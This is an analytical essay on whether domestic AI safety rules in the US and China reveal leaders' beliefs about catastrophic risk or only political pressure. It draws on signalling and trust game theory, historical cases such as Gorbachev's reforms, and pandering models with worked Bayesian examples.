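# Do domestic AI rules show what leaders believe about catastrophic risk, or only what pressed on them?

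## What a rival government is trying to learn

Some governments have begun to write rules for AI companies that address catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. These rules include statutes, regulations, executive orders and accords between governments and companies, and some are not binding. The United States and China are competing to build the most powerful AI systems, and each would like to know whether the other's leaders fear the technology enough to slow down if the race became dangerous. A safety rule seems to be evidence of that fear, but its strength as evidence depends on why the rule exists, since a president might sign it out of fear of catastrophe or out of fear of losing the next election.

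China's planned AI law shows the difficulty. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). China still had no unified national AI law, the business magazine Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) recommends requirements that such a law could include. Regulators would make developers test for catastrophic risks and keep frontier safety policies, which commit a developer in advance to particular precautions once a model shows particular dangerous abilities. California already has a law of this type, Senate Bill 53.

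One argument for the proposal is that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's would make Chinese officials' frequent calls for international cooperation on AI safety more credible. Americans have little reason to take those calls seriously while Chinese developers disclose less about safety than American ones do.

A sceptic can grant all of this about the law's content and still reject the conclusion. If the law passes, its text would be the same whether Xi Jinping feared losing control of AI or nobody at the top cared much either way. In the second case, some well-placed scientists might have worn down a ministry, and the largest developers might have wanted paperwork that small competitors couldn't afford. The benchmark, California's SB 53, is also low enough that a government indifferent to catastrophe could easily match it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal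 Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough", and criticises it for providing no systematic way to verify compliance.

### Why intentions matter and speeches settle little

A government deciding whether to hold its developers back for a year to fix a safety problem can't rely only on its own estimate of catastrophic risk. It also has to predict what its rival would do. If the rival would slow down too, the government loses little by pausing and both countries are safer. If the rival would use the year to pull ahead, the pause may be the worst option available.

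Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that a country that acquired powerful AI well before anyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that technology will allow this, but a government that expects its rival to threaten its survival may still attack first, or rush its own AI development and take more risks. They add that the fearful government doesn't have to be certain of its rival's goodwill, only confident enough not to start a war. Even partial evidence about the rival's intentions is therefore useful.

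Speeches give a rival government little evidence of what a leader believes about catastrophic risk. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A leader who meant this would say it, but so would one who planned to drop the idea as soon as it became inconvenient, because saying it commits neither of them to anything. Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, that when the language of a real risk also justifies shutting out a competitor, listeners struggle to tell one purpose from the other. When the American company Anthropic called for slower AI development in 2026, the Chinese newspaper Global Times denounced the call as a "Cold War" tactic.

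The summits of autumn 2026 are just as hard to interpret. In September, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. During the same visit to Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions make Xi look more worried, but he also has reasons to favor coordination because his country is behind, just as Trump has reasons to dismiss it because his is ahead.

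Speeches still have some value, because subordinates learn from them what they may work on and because they make some later moves embarrassing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, considered Chinese leaders' statements worth collecting in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, prefers to measure Beijing's regulations and promises against observable, unresolved safety failures. That is a good test of whether the governance works but a weaker test of sincerity, because a leader can fear AI and still oversee an ineffective regulator.

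### Signals and reassurance

A signal is anything a government says or does from which outsiders infer something they cannot see. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which concerns AI companies rather than states, starts from the premise that nobody can detect intentions directly. Observers can instead look for signals that are hard to fake. The paper gives the example of poisonous frogs, whose bright colours warn off predators. Harmless frogs that copy the colours get the same protection and make the warning less reliable. Similarly, a government that is indifferent to safety can copy a safety rule.

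The usual remedy is a price. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023). CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down or failing to deliver. The report distinguishes four kinds, largely by when the price falls due:

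- Tying hands means committing in public, for instance to test AI models, so that breaking the promise later brings a penalty at home or abroad.
- Sunk costs come at the start. CSET's examples are licensing and registration requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall in the future, as with sustained verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.
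- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, belongs here.

Under this scheme, a licensing law counts as costly. But companies bear the cost first, and it affects leaders only if they care about angry donors, slower progress or a lost lead. A rival also learns nothing about which kind of government it faces if an indifferent government would accept the same cost just as readily. Game theorists have built a stricter test into formal models of trust, which asks whether a different kind of government would lose too much by copying the action.

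CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional. Domestic rules are often unintended signals, because legislators write them with voters and companies in mind, but foreign governments read them too. Such a rule is useful evidence because nobody staged it to fool a foreign intelligence service, though whatever shaped it may have no bearing on what the foreign government wants to know.

Reassurance is narrower than a signal of concern. A government reassures a rival by convincing it that the rival's restraint would be reciprocated and not exploited. Restraint here means holding back development or deployment when going faster is possible. (Patell and Guest use the word to mean a promise not to threaten other states' survival with AI one already has.) A leader can be sincere about the danger and still reassure nobody. Dong writes that, from Washington's point of view, a safety pledge without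 outside verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". The problem would remain if the United States and China worked on safety separately, which Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel", because each would have to judge the other largely by what it did at home.

### Three questions that look like one

People arguing about foreign AI rules tend to treat three questions as one: what the leaders believe about catastrophic risk, why their government adopted the rule, and how the state would act in a race. The answers can be very different, as a hypothetical case shows.

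A prime minister privately thinks that AI could kill millions. After a scandal over chatbots and children, parliament passes a licensing law, with support from two large developers who expect it to keep out small competitors. The prime minister has little interest in the law and thinks it useless against the real danger, but lets it through. Then intelligence arrives that a hostile neighbour is close to a breakthrough. The prime minister orders the national laboratory to hurry, believing that a dangerous AI would be bad at home but worse in the neighbour's hands.

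A second prime minister might find talk of catastrophe silly. The law would still pass for the same reasons, but this prime minister would see no great prize in more powerful AI, have a budget to balance, and let the laboratory idle. A rival who took the law as proof of fear, and assumed that a fearful government would hold back, would be wrong about the first government. The rival would correctly predict that the second would hold back, but only by luck, since fear had nothing to do with it.

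Real examples of leaders acting at odds with their fears are easy to find. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, remarks that Silicon Valley's leaders keep warning of doomsday while racing to build the technology, often saying China leaves them no choice. Heads of government could reason the same way as these company heads.

Careful observers also conflate these questions. The Reuters report in The Straits Times infers from China's regulatory frameworks and public statements that the authorities regard AI escaping human oversight as serious enough to plan for. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, because the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Both inferences seem sound for the officials who drafted the documents.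 They are weaker for Xi, although he did call for early warning and emergency response on AI at a Politburo session in April 2025, and they leave open whether China would slow down. Zhang and colleagues also observe that existing Chinese measures mainly target content and security harms, with little aimed at catastrophe. One would expect that pattern if concern had reached the planners before it reached the binding rules, but also if the concern were mostly talk.

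### Whose beliefs count

The leaders who matter here are the few people who would decide how the state acts in an AI race, not "the authorities" in general. Their positions in government differ from one constitution to another.

In a presidential system such as the American one, the people to watch are the president and whichever security and economic officials the president listens to. Congress can pass laws and withhold money, but it does not manage an AI race from week to week. A state governor has even less say, so Newsom's views on catastrophe are poor evidence of what Trump thinks. In a parliamentary system, the group is the prime minister and a handful of senior ministers, who keep their posts only while a majority supports them. In a coalition, it also includes the leader of a smaller party if that leader holds a veto. In a one-party state such as China, it is the party's general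 secretary, the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee and a few trusted security and economic officials. The agencies that draft AI rules rank lower, and expert bodies lower still. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes one such body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a gathering of leading experts that faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence.

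Executives of AI companies fall outside the definition, even though their companies do most of the AI development. Rivals may not make that distinction. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. An accurate reading of today's leaders can also become outdated. Patell and Guest caution that a state's intentions change as officials come and go, and as the same officials change their minds, perhaps most of all when great power comes within reach.

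### Five explanations for one rule

A government may adopt an AI rule for several reasons. The simplest is that its leaders think the risk is serious and want protection from it, and this is the only explanation that bears directly on what they believe. Leaders may also be responding to voters who want something done, though those voters may be thinking of jobs or their children's chatbots rather than mass death. Or they may be responding to interest groups such as companies, unions and donors, which all stand to gain or lose from the rule. A large developer may even welcome a burden that would drive a small one out of business.

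Two further explanations come from research on policymaking. An advocacy coalition is a lasting alliance of groups, officials and experts who work together for a policy because they share beliefs about it, whereas an interest group depends more on a material stake. The coalition often has a draft bill ready when a scandal makes legislators pay attention. A legislative entrepreneur is a legislator who puts unusual effort into getting one measure adopted, such as by finding votes, amending it to win over opponents, and trying again the next year if it fails. Without that person, the law might not pass, even if the views of the public and the leaders were unchanged.

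All of these explanations can be true of the same rule. A coalition writes the draft, a stubborn legislator carries it, polls make it safe to support, the big companies drop their objections in return for a weaker clause, and a worried president signs with relief. Since no single explanation accounts for such a law, a rival government learns more by asking what the leaders would have done if the others had not been involved.

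Pressure can also come from people who are themselves afraid. Zhang and colleagues recount that in September 2024 the Chinese scientists and scholars Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan joined foreign experts in calling on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. If such lobbying one day produced a binding Chinese law, the sceptic would be right about where the law came from, but wrong to conclude that nobody in China took the danger seriously. The people who feared it would rank a level or two below those who decide. Some of the scientists might brief members of the Standing Committee, but they would not take part in its decision on whether to slow down.

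## How a domestic rule can inform a rival

Game theorists who study trust between hostile states usually imagine two kinds of state. A security-seeking state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than take advantage of it, while a greedy state would take advantage. Each government knows which kind of state it runs but has to guess about the other. In an AI race, cooperating might mean keeping to an agreed limit on training larger models, and defecting might mean secretly breaking that limit.

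In "The Domestic Sources of International Trust", published in the American Political Science Review in 2026, the political scientists Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus used such a model to work out when a government's choices at home can lead a foreign rival to trust it. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, they argue that domestic policies can reveal something about a state's intentions abroad without letting a rival that may be untrustworthy exploit it. Whether a policy does this depends on two conditions, and AI rules that meet one tend to fall short on the other.

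### Why distrust blocks the first step

Both kinds of state prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and both do worst when they cooperate and the rival cheats. They differ over cheating a rival that cooperates. A greedy state likes that outcome best of all, while a security-seeking state likes mutual cooperation best. (It may rank cheating slightly above or slightly below mutual defection.) With the numbers that McManus and her coauthors use in their figures, the payoffs are:

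| Outcome | Security-seeking state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| It cheats a cooperative rival | L = −0.1 | H = 1.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the rival cheats | −k = −0.9 | −0.9 |

Suppose the two states, A and B, meet only once and choose at the same moment. A is security-seeking and thinks that B is too with probability p. If B is security-seeking it will cooperate, and if it is greedy it will cheat. Cooperating then earns A a payoff of 1 with probability p and −k with probability 1 − p. Defecting earns L with probability p and otherwise nothing. So A cooperates when

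$$p - (1-p)k \ge pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{k}{1+k-L}.$$

With the table's values, the threshold is 0.9/2, or 0.45. A peaceful state that thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is peaceful will therefore defect, even though it would much prefer that both cooperate.

A's trust in B isn't enough either. If B thinks there is only a 20% chance that A is peaceful, B defects even if B itself is peaceful. A can work this out, so A defects too, even if it is confident that B is peaceful.

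The usual remedy is to precede the larger decision with a choice that reveals whether each state is security-seeking or greedy. Security-seeking states cooperate in this first period and greedy ones don't. In the second period, when the states face the larger decision, a security-seeking state cooperates only with a rival that cooperated in the first. If the stakes are equal in both periods and later gains count as much as earlier ones, the prospect of a second period makes cooperating in the first more attractive. Cooperating in the first period then earns a total of 2 over both periods if the rival is security-seeking, and the threshold drops to k/(2 + k − L), or 0.30.

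A cooperative first step also reveals nothing when a greedy state is fairly sure that its rival is cooperative, because the greedy state will then cooperate in the first period so that it can cheat in the second. At these values, this happens once its confidence passes a ceiling of k/(1 + k), about 0.47.

Below the floor, both states defect in both periods even if both are peaceful. This situation matters for enduring rivals because one of them may have come to want peace, through exhaustion or new leadership, and still not dare to make the first gesture.

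A smaller gesture would carry less risk, but it would also be easier for a greedy state to fake. Andrew Kydd, whose work on trust is the basis for much of this modelling, concluded that a gesture of the right size always exists in principle. Critics reply that governments can't calibrate gestures so finely. Armies change their deployments all the time, and a rival may not notice that a few missiles have gone, let alone know how to interpret it. A rival would have at least as much trouble noticing that an AI laboratory had delayed a training run by two months.

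### A choice the rival cannot spoil

McManus and her coauthors make one change to this model, letting the first-period choice be a domestic one whose payoff may depend only a little on what the rival does. They call this "independence." Welfare reform is highly independent because its costs and benefits are nearly the same whatever foreign governments do. Press freedom is less independent because a foreign power can run influence campaigns through a free press. Arms cuts are hardly independent at all.

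In the model, β measures independence on a scale from 0 to 1. When β is 0, the model reduces to the one above. When β is 1, a state's first-period payoff does not depend on its rival's behaviour. If β is above k/(1 + k − L) for both states, peaceful states can begin to build trust even when each is almost certain that the other is greedy.

That is the same fraction as the trust threshold, 0.45. Suppose that a share β of the payoff comes from the choice itself, as if the rival had cooperated, and the rest depends on what the rival really does. Against a rival that is sure to cheat, cooperating then earns β − (1 − β)k and defecting earns βL. Setting these equal gives the earlier formula with β in place of p, so independence from the rival's choice can substitute for trust. A state can also rely on some of each. With β at 0.3, a peaceful state needs to put only about a 21% chance on its rival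 being peaceful, even if it ignores any later gains.

Independence also takes away a greedy state's excuse. A government that refuses to cut its missiles can always claim that its rival would have cheated, but it can't use that excuse for refusing a domestic reform that the rival had no power to spoil. And once β is above the threshold, the first step can be as large as the government likes, so it no longer has to find a gesture of the right size.

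A reform can impose a heavy burden at home and still be independent, because that burden doesn't vary with what the rival does.

The other condition is correlation. The rival learns something only if governments that want one thing at home tend to want a particular thing abroad. It can't infer a country's foreign intentions from its speed limits, for example. In the model, a moderate correlation is enough, though the rival learns more from a stronger one. The correlation also depends on who is watching. McManus and her coauthors give the example of Turkey. If Islam took on a larger public role there, European analysts would probably expect less cooperation from Turkey, while analysts in an Islamist state might expect more.

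Domestic pressure weakens the correlation between a leader's policy at home and what he or she wants abroad. The model leaves this pressure out. Its only players are two states, with no voters, companies or legislature, and each picks the policy that suits its own preferences. A government that picks a policy against its preferences ends up less satisfied, so it has a reason to follow them. But a leader who would lose office by refusing a reform may accept it whatever he or she wants abroad. Pandering, choosing a policy because it is popular, weakens the inference in the same way.

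Related work suggests that foreign observers take such constraints into account. In *Research*, Goldfien describes a study with Joseph that used the CIA's daily briefings to the American president to measure how important analysts thought each foreign leader was each week. Leaders of heavily constrained regimes seemed no more important to the analysts at any stage of a conflict than in peacetime, but leaders under moderate constraints did seem to matter when a crisis might escalate.

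In a working paper on rivalries, Goldfien also argues that doves make peace more successfully in autocracies than in democracies, where they have more trouble winning domestic support for it. If that is right, domestic constraints can hide a leader's concern as well as create a false appearance of it. A worried president whose party would revolt over an AI rule may not produce one, and a rival shouldn't take the absence of a rule as proof of indifference.

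### Moscow in the 1980s and Seoul in 1961

The main historical case is the end of the Cold War. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Ronald Reagan's officials believed that the Soviet Union had broken every arms agreement it had signed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but unilateral cuts would have looked dangerous in Moscow and might not have persuaded anyone in Washington.

At home Gorbachev had more freedom. In 1986 he let the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, which impressed some sceptics in Washington, according to George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Glasnost loosened limits on speech and the press, while perestroika legalised private enterprise and let state firms set output by demand. Soviet leaders expected these reforms to reduce corruption and improve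 the economy, and the West could do little to spoil those benefits. Shultz, an economist by training, even gave Gorbachev advice.

By 1987 the reforms had helped convince senior American officials that they could do business with Moscow. That December the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. Six months later Reagan said in Red Square that he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire.

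Kydd had earlier treated the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal from Moscow. McManus and her coauthors think that domestic reform came first and made the treaty easier to reach. That order holds for Sakharov and the early economic laws, but some of the most striking evidence, the 80,000 visas and the party conference that approved contested elections, dates from 1988, after the signing. Gorbachev had also made large concessions in the missile talks, such as no longer tying a deal to limits on American missile defence. The treaty might have come without the reforms, but it would probably have met more resistance in the Senate. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, credited glasnost and perestroika with improving relations.

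It also matters which reforms the Americans found convincing. A Soviet leader who wanted a stronger economy to win the arms race might have legalised private firms, but he would have had much less reason to free dissidents or let critics publish. Those measures went against the wish for control that Washington associated with Soviet aggression, so American officials could learn more about Gorbachev from them than from economic reforms alone.

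South Korea is a stranger case because repression there reassured Washington. In May 1961, Park Chung-hee and other officers overthrew an elected government. Park had once had Communist ties, and an American intelligence estimate could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent, so Washington withheld support and waited.

Park's government cracked down on Communists and pushed through economic reforms by authoritarian means. In October the American ambassador, Samuel Berger, reported to Washington that the regime was energetic and much more vigilant against Communist subversion. President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year, and South Korea later sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam.

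In one version of the model, which fits these events, one state trusts the other too little to cooperate at first. The second state therefore cooperates alone, knowing that it will get nothing back in the first period. It can accept this if its choice is independent enough and it is reasonably confident that the first state will act in good faith later. Park had little doubt that Washington would back a government once it believed that government was anti-Communist.

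The Korean case is weaker evidence about the United States and China than the Soviet one, because South Korea was an American client rather than a rival, and the Americans wanted to know which side Park was on. Park's choices may also have been less independent than the paper assumes. It notes that he had strong views of his own about how to run the country, but he also badly needed American aid, and a government in that position has a reason to stage whatever its patron would like to see.

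Both cases illustrate the model, and McManus and her coauthors chose them because older theories had trouble explaining them. They are useful for showing how trust could grow out of domestic policy, but a government can't learn from them how often a rival's reforms have misled observers.

### Reporting duties and slowdowns

Applying the two conditions to AI rules goes beyond anything in the article, and it takes some judgement about what each rule costs.

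A law might require developers to report dangerous capabilities and serious accidents to a regulator. Its main benefit is that the government learns what companies on its own territory are building, whether or not the rival has a similar law. The drawbacks are paperwork and some risk that a published report will help foreign competitors. A government could therefore pass such a law even if it deeply distrusted its rival.

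A rule that slows development is different, because the value of a pause depends mostly on whether the rival pauses too. If the rival carries on, the pause provides only partial safety, since a catastrophe that starts in a foreign laboratory can cross borders. So β is close to 0, and the problem of trust is as serious as before.

The reporting law is also easy to adopt for a government indifferent to catastrophic risk. The argument for domestic signals holds only if a greedy state would dislike the reform itself, as hardliners in Moscow disliked freeing dissidents. A government set on winning the AI race has no such reason to oppose reporting, and might even welcome it as a way to learn which company was furthest ahead. A rival would learn far more from the slowdown, but distrust makes the slowdown harder to adopt than the reporting law.

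Some rules are also useless as signals because a government could want them whether or not it feared catastrophe. A law that makes companies guard their models against theft would appeal to a government worried that thieves might remove the safeguards, but it would appeal just as much to one that wanted to keep its lead. Rules on political content, such as China's, are independent enough of the wish to lead, but they have almost nothing to do with fear of losing control of AI.

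A rule that meets both conditions would probably take something away from the government itself. One candidate is a rule creating a regulator that could inspect the military's and the intelligence services' own AI projects and stop their use at home if they failed safety tests. Officials who feared a disaster on their own soil would have a reason to want such a regulator whatever the rival did, while those who saw AI mainly as a weapon would hate it. Even this rule would be only partly independent of the rival, because the rival may be the first to finish any project the regulator stops.

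A rival that found such a rule would still have to judge whether the leader would reciprocate its restraint. A leader who feared catastrophe but trusted only his or her own country to build AI safely might exploit that restraint, and would then count as greedy in the model. The rule is useful to the rival only if it correlates with willingness to reciprocate, and concern about catastrophe is just one link between the two.

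### Open politics and the opposition

An older argument treats the politics around a policy as evidence, as well as the policy itself. Kydd argued in 1997 that security-seeking states can usually recognise each other, and that modern democracies are especially easy to recognise because they argue about policy in public. A foreign embassy can read the debates, see who wanted what, and watch how a government treats minorities and weaker neighbours. By this reasoning, foreign governments can learn more about the motives behind an American AI law, which has a long public record of debate, than about those behind a Chinese one, where most of the argument is hidden.

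Public debate could be staged, and several scholars have tried to explain why a foreign government should believe any of it. James Fearon's 1994 explanation was audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a public threat and then back down. Because voters can easily remove a leader, elected leaders should suffer more for bluffing and so bluff less.

Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, added an opposition party. In this model, the government and the opposition each declare publicly whether they support using force, and the rival state draws conclusions from both declarations. The opposition wants to win the next election, so it has no reason to help the government bluff. If it supports the threat, the rival has grounds to think the government means it. Adding the opposition lowers the probability of war because the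 rival can better predict what the other state will do.

*Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) tested this idea against the rival view that democracy mainly constrains leaders. If the rival view is right, a state threatened by a democracy should doubt the threat and resist. If democracy mainly reveals what leaders want, the state should take the threat seriously and resist less. In data on militarised disputes from 1816 to 1980, states were less likely to respond with force when the challenger was a democracy. The difference was as large as that between facing a minor power and a major one.

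That left the theory without a reason why an opposition party's words might carry weight, since the party controls no army and can sign no treaty. *Politics at the Water's Edge* (Ramsay 2004) offers one. In its model, the opposition knows how competent the government is at foreign policy, but the voters and the foreign rival do not. The opposition either endorses the government or declines to. The rival then makes an offer, the government accepts it or goes to war, and the voters choose between government and opposition.

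Voters and the rival hear the same endorsement, so the opposition can't tell them different things. The opposition also wants both to win office and to see the country do well in the crisis. Praising the government may lose it votes, but criticising the government may weaken the country's position against the rival. The endorsement would be much harder to believe if the opposition cared only about votes.

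Ramsay gives the example of the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, which began just after Thomas Dewey won the Republican nomination for president. The Truman administration repeatedly sent a senior diplomat to Dewey's advisers to secure the candidate's support, because it thought Moscow would be listening.

The evidence for all this has not held up well. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the most commonly used data sets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. The outcomes recorded in them were also poor measures of whether a threat had worked. In Schultz's test, for example, a state that doesn't respond with force may have given in or may have ignored the threat. Using a data set built for the purpose, Downes and Sechser found that threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other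 states.

Potter and Baum defend part of the idea. They studied 35 years of military disputes and found that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only where the media reach widely and the opposition is strong. Where either condition is missing, leaders can drop their threats with little fear of punishment, so threats from some democracies should be more credible than threats from others.

*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2023) argues that leaders' choices at home shape what other countries expect of them in a crisis, especially when the domestic issue is prominent and its costs resemble those of a crisis. These findings don't carry straight over to AI rules, because a threat depends on the rival believing that the leader will fight, while reassurance depends on it believing that the leader will hold back. One domestic choice can affect both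 beliefs. A president who forced an AI law past the country's richest companies might well seem unwilling to back down. Beijing could believe that completely and still doubt that the president would stop racing if China did.

So the poor record of democratic threats doesn't refute the claim that domestic policy can reassure, but it does weaken the more general belief that elections make a government easy to read. Public politics can also make a rival less confident. The University of Oxford's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds* reports research by Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown, who found that growing polarisation in the United States lowers foreign confidence in its commitments, whichever party governs. A rival might believe that one president is sincere about AI safety and still expect the next to drop the policy.

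In the argument over an AI rule, praise from the party that wrote it is weak evidence that the danger is real, and so is an attack from a party that attacks everything. The opposition models suggest giving some weight to the opposition's agreement that the danger is real if the opposition would gain votes by calling the rule a sham and its senior members have seen the same intelligence as the president. That agreement deserves much less weight if the rule is popular, because both parties would then have a reason to support it even if nobody in either party was afraid.

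## How pressure changes what a rule shows

Leaders who privately think catastrophic AI risk is serious will often sign the same popular law as leaders who don't. A rule is evidence of concern only to the extent that concerned leaders adopt it more often than unconcerned ones. If both would adopt it nine times out of ten, its adoption doesn't help a rival tell which kind of leader it faces.

The trust model of McManus and her coauthors leaves out domestic pressure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much difference that pressure makes. Analysts start with a prior, the probability they gave to the leader's being concerned before the rule appeared. They multiply it by the probability that a concerned leader would adopt the rule, then divide by the overall probability of adoption, counting both kinds of leader. With C for a concerned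 leader, U for an unconcerned one and R for adoption of the rule, the new probability (the posterior) is

$$P(C\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R\mid C)\,P(C)+P(R\mid U)\,P(U)}$$

### The same rule under different pressure

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose analysts in a rival capital think there is a 30% chance that a leader is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. With little pressure either way, 60% of concerned leaders and 10% of unconcerned ones would adopt a certain AI rule. Out of 1,000 such leaders, 300 are concerned and 180 of those adopt the rule. Of the 700 unconcerned leaders, 70 adopt it. So 180 of the 250 adopters are concerned, or 72%.

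If voters and campaigners are demanding the rule, 90% of concerned leaders adopt it, but so do 70% of unconcerned leaders. That makes 270 concerned adopters and 490 unconcerned ones, so the probability that an adopter is concerned is only 36%. If the pressure is strongly against the rule, the adoption rates might fall to 30% and 2%. Then 90 of the 104 adopters are concerned, and the probability is 87%.

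| Pressure | Concerned leaders who adopt | Unconcerned leaders who adopt | Chance of concern after adoption | Chance of concern after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| Strong, for the rule | 90% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| Strong, against the rule | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |

Adopting the popular rule raises the estimate only from 30% to 36%. Refusing it lowers the estimate to about 13%, because hardly any concerned leader would turn down a rule that voters were also demanding. When leaders are under pressure to reject the rule, analysts learn much less from a refusal, because most concerned leaders would give in and refuse too.

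Analysts therefore need to estimate the pressure as well as read the rule. Suppose that, before considering the rule, they think little pressure and strong pressure are equally likely. Once the rule has passed, strong pressure is about three times as likely as little pressure, because 76% of all leaders adopt the rule under strong pressure and only 25% do under little. The chance that the leader is concerned is then 45%. Simply averaging the 72% chance under little pressure and the 36% chance under strong pressure would overstate it.

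The adoption rates have to come from judgement, because nobody can watch 1,000 leaders face the same decision. Research on why politicians give in to voters and lobbies can at least suggest when an unconcerned leader would probably adopt a rule.

### Why leaders follow opinion

In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, was facing a difficult re-election when he proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. According to Snyder (2011), Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. But his opponent had made Communist infiltration an issue, and the public was frightened. A Soviet analyst who took the law as proof that Warren shared the fear would have been wrong.

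Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this behaviour in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). They count a popular choice as pandering only if the leader knows that a different policy would be better for voters. Executives in the model vary in competence, which voters want but can't observe. Voters see which policy the executive chose, but they may not learn how it turned out before the election. They start with an opinion about which policy is probably right. A competent executive would usually agree with them, so an unpopular choice looks like a mistake until it proves right. As Snyder explains, voters therefore keep an incumbent who made the popular choice unless it proves wrong, but keep one who made an unpopular choice only if it proves right.

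An executive panders only if the choice could decide the election. Incumbents who are far enough ahead lose only if a policy visibly fails, and those who are far enough behind win only if it visibly succeeds, so both do best by choosing whatever they think will work. The temptation to pander is greatest in a close contest when voters are unlikely to learn whether the policy worked before they vote.

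Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, added outside shocks to the model, such as a currency crisis that the politician sees coming but voters can't separate from the effects of policy. A big shock in either direction settles the election, so the politician has no reason to pander. After a medium-sized bad shock, a politician who would otherwise lose chooses the popular policy as a last gamble. After a medium-sized good one, the politician chooses it to guard against having misjudged which policy is right.

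Some evidence supports this pattern. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* describes a study by Canes-Wrone and Shotts of 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. Presidents followed public opinion most closely as re-election approached, and those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. Budgets are very different from catastrophic risk, but the finding gives analysts a reason to check a leader's approval rating and the date of the next election.

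Rules against AI catastrophe seem especially open to pandering because voters would struggle to judge them. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the rule worked or that it was never needed. An attentive press may not solve this problem. In a model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, news coverage usually discourages pandering, but politicians may still pander if they expect journalists, even unbiased ones, to attack a sound but unpopular policy by mistake.

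Leaders may also pander to show that they share voters' values. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), modelled an official who knows which of two actions would serve the public, while voters only think that one of them is more likely to. Some officials share the public's interests and some have opposite ones. Every official gets a satisfaction G from personally taking the action he or she prefers, and a benefit R from being in office. Behaviour depends on the ratio

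$$\delta = \frac{d\,(G+R)}{G}$$

where d is the discount that the official applies to future rewards. The ratio compares the value of another term with the value of acting on conviction now. If it is above 1 and voters get no feedback before the election, every official takes the popular action. Voters learn nothing about the official from that choice, and neither would a foreign government.

If the ratio is below 1, officials do what they prefer, so their choices are evidence of their preferences. Suppose that 60% of officials share the public's interests and that the popular action is right 70% of the time. An official who takes the popular action then has a 78% chance of sharing those interests, compared with 39% for one who takes the unpopular action. Voters therefore re-elect only officials who took the popular action, even though no official pandered.

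High stakes can lead an official who would otherwise pander to follow conviction. With G and R both at 1 and d at 0.9, the ratio is 1.8 and the official panders. If one decision matters enough that acting on conviction is worth 3, the ratio for that decision falls to 0.6 and the official follows conviction. Maskin and Tirole give the example of going to war. A leader who believed that AI might kill millions would presumably see an AI rule as a similar decision, while a leader who thought the danger was hype would see little at stake and readily sign whatever was popular. Popular rules would then be poor evidence of concern and unpopular ones good evidence, as in the invented numbers above.

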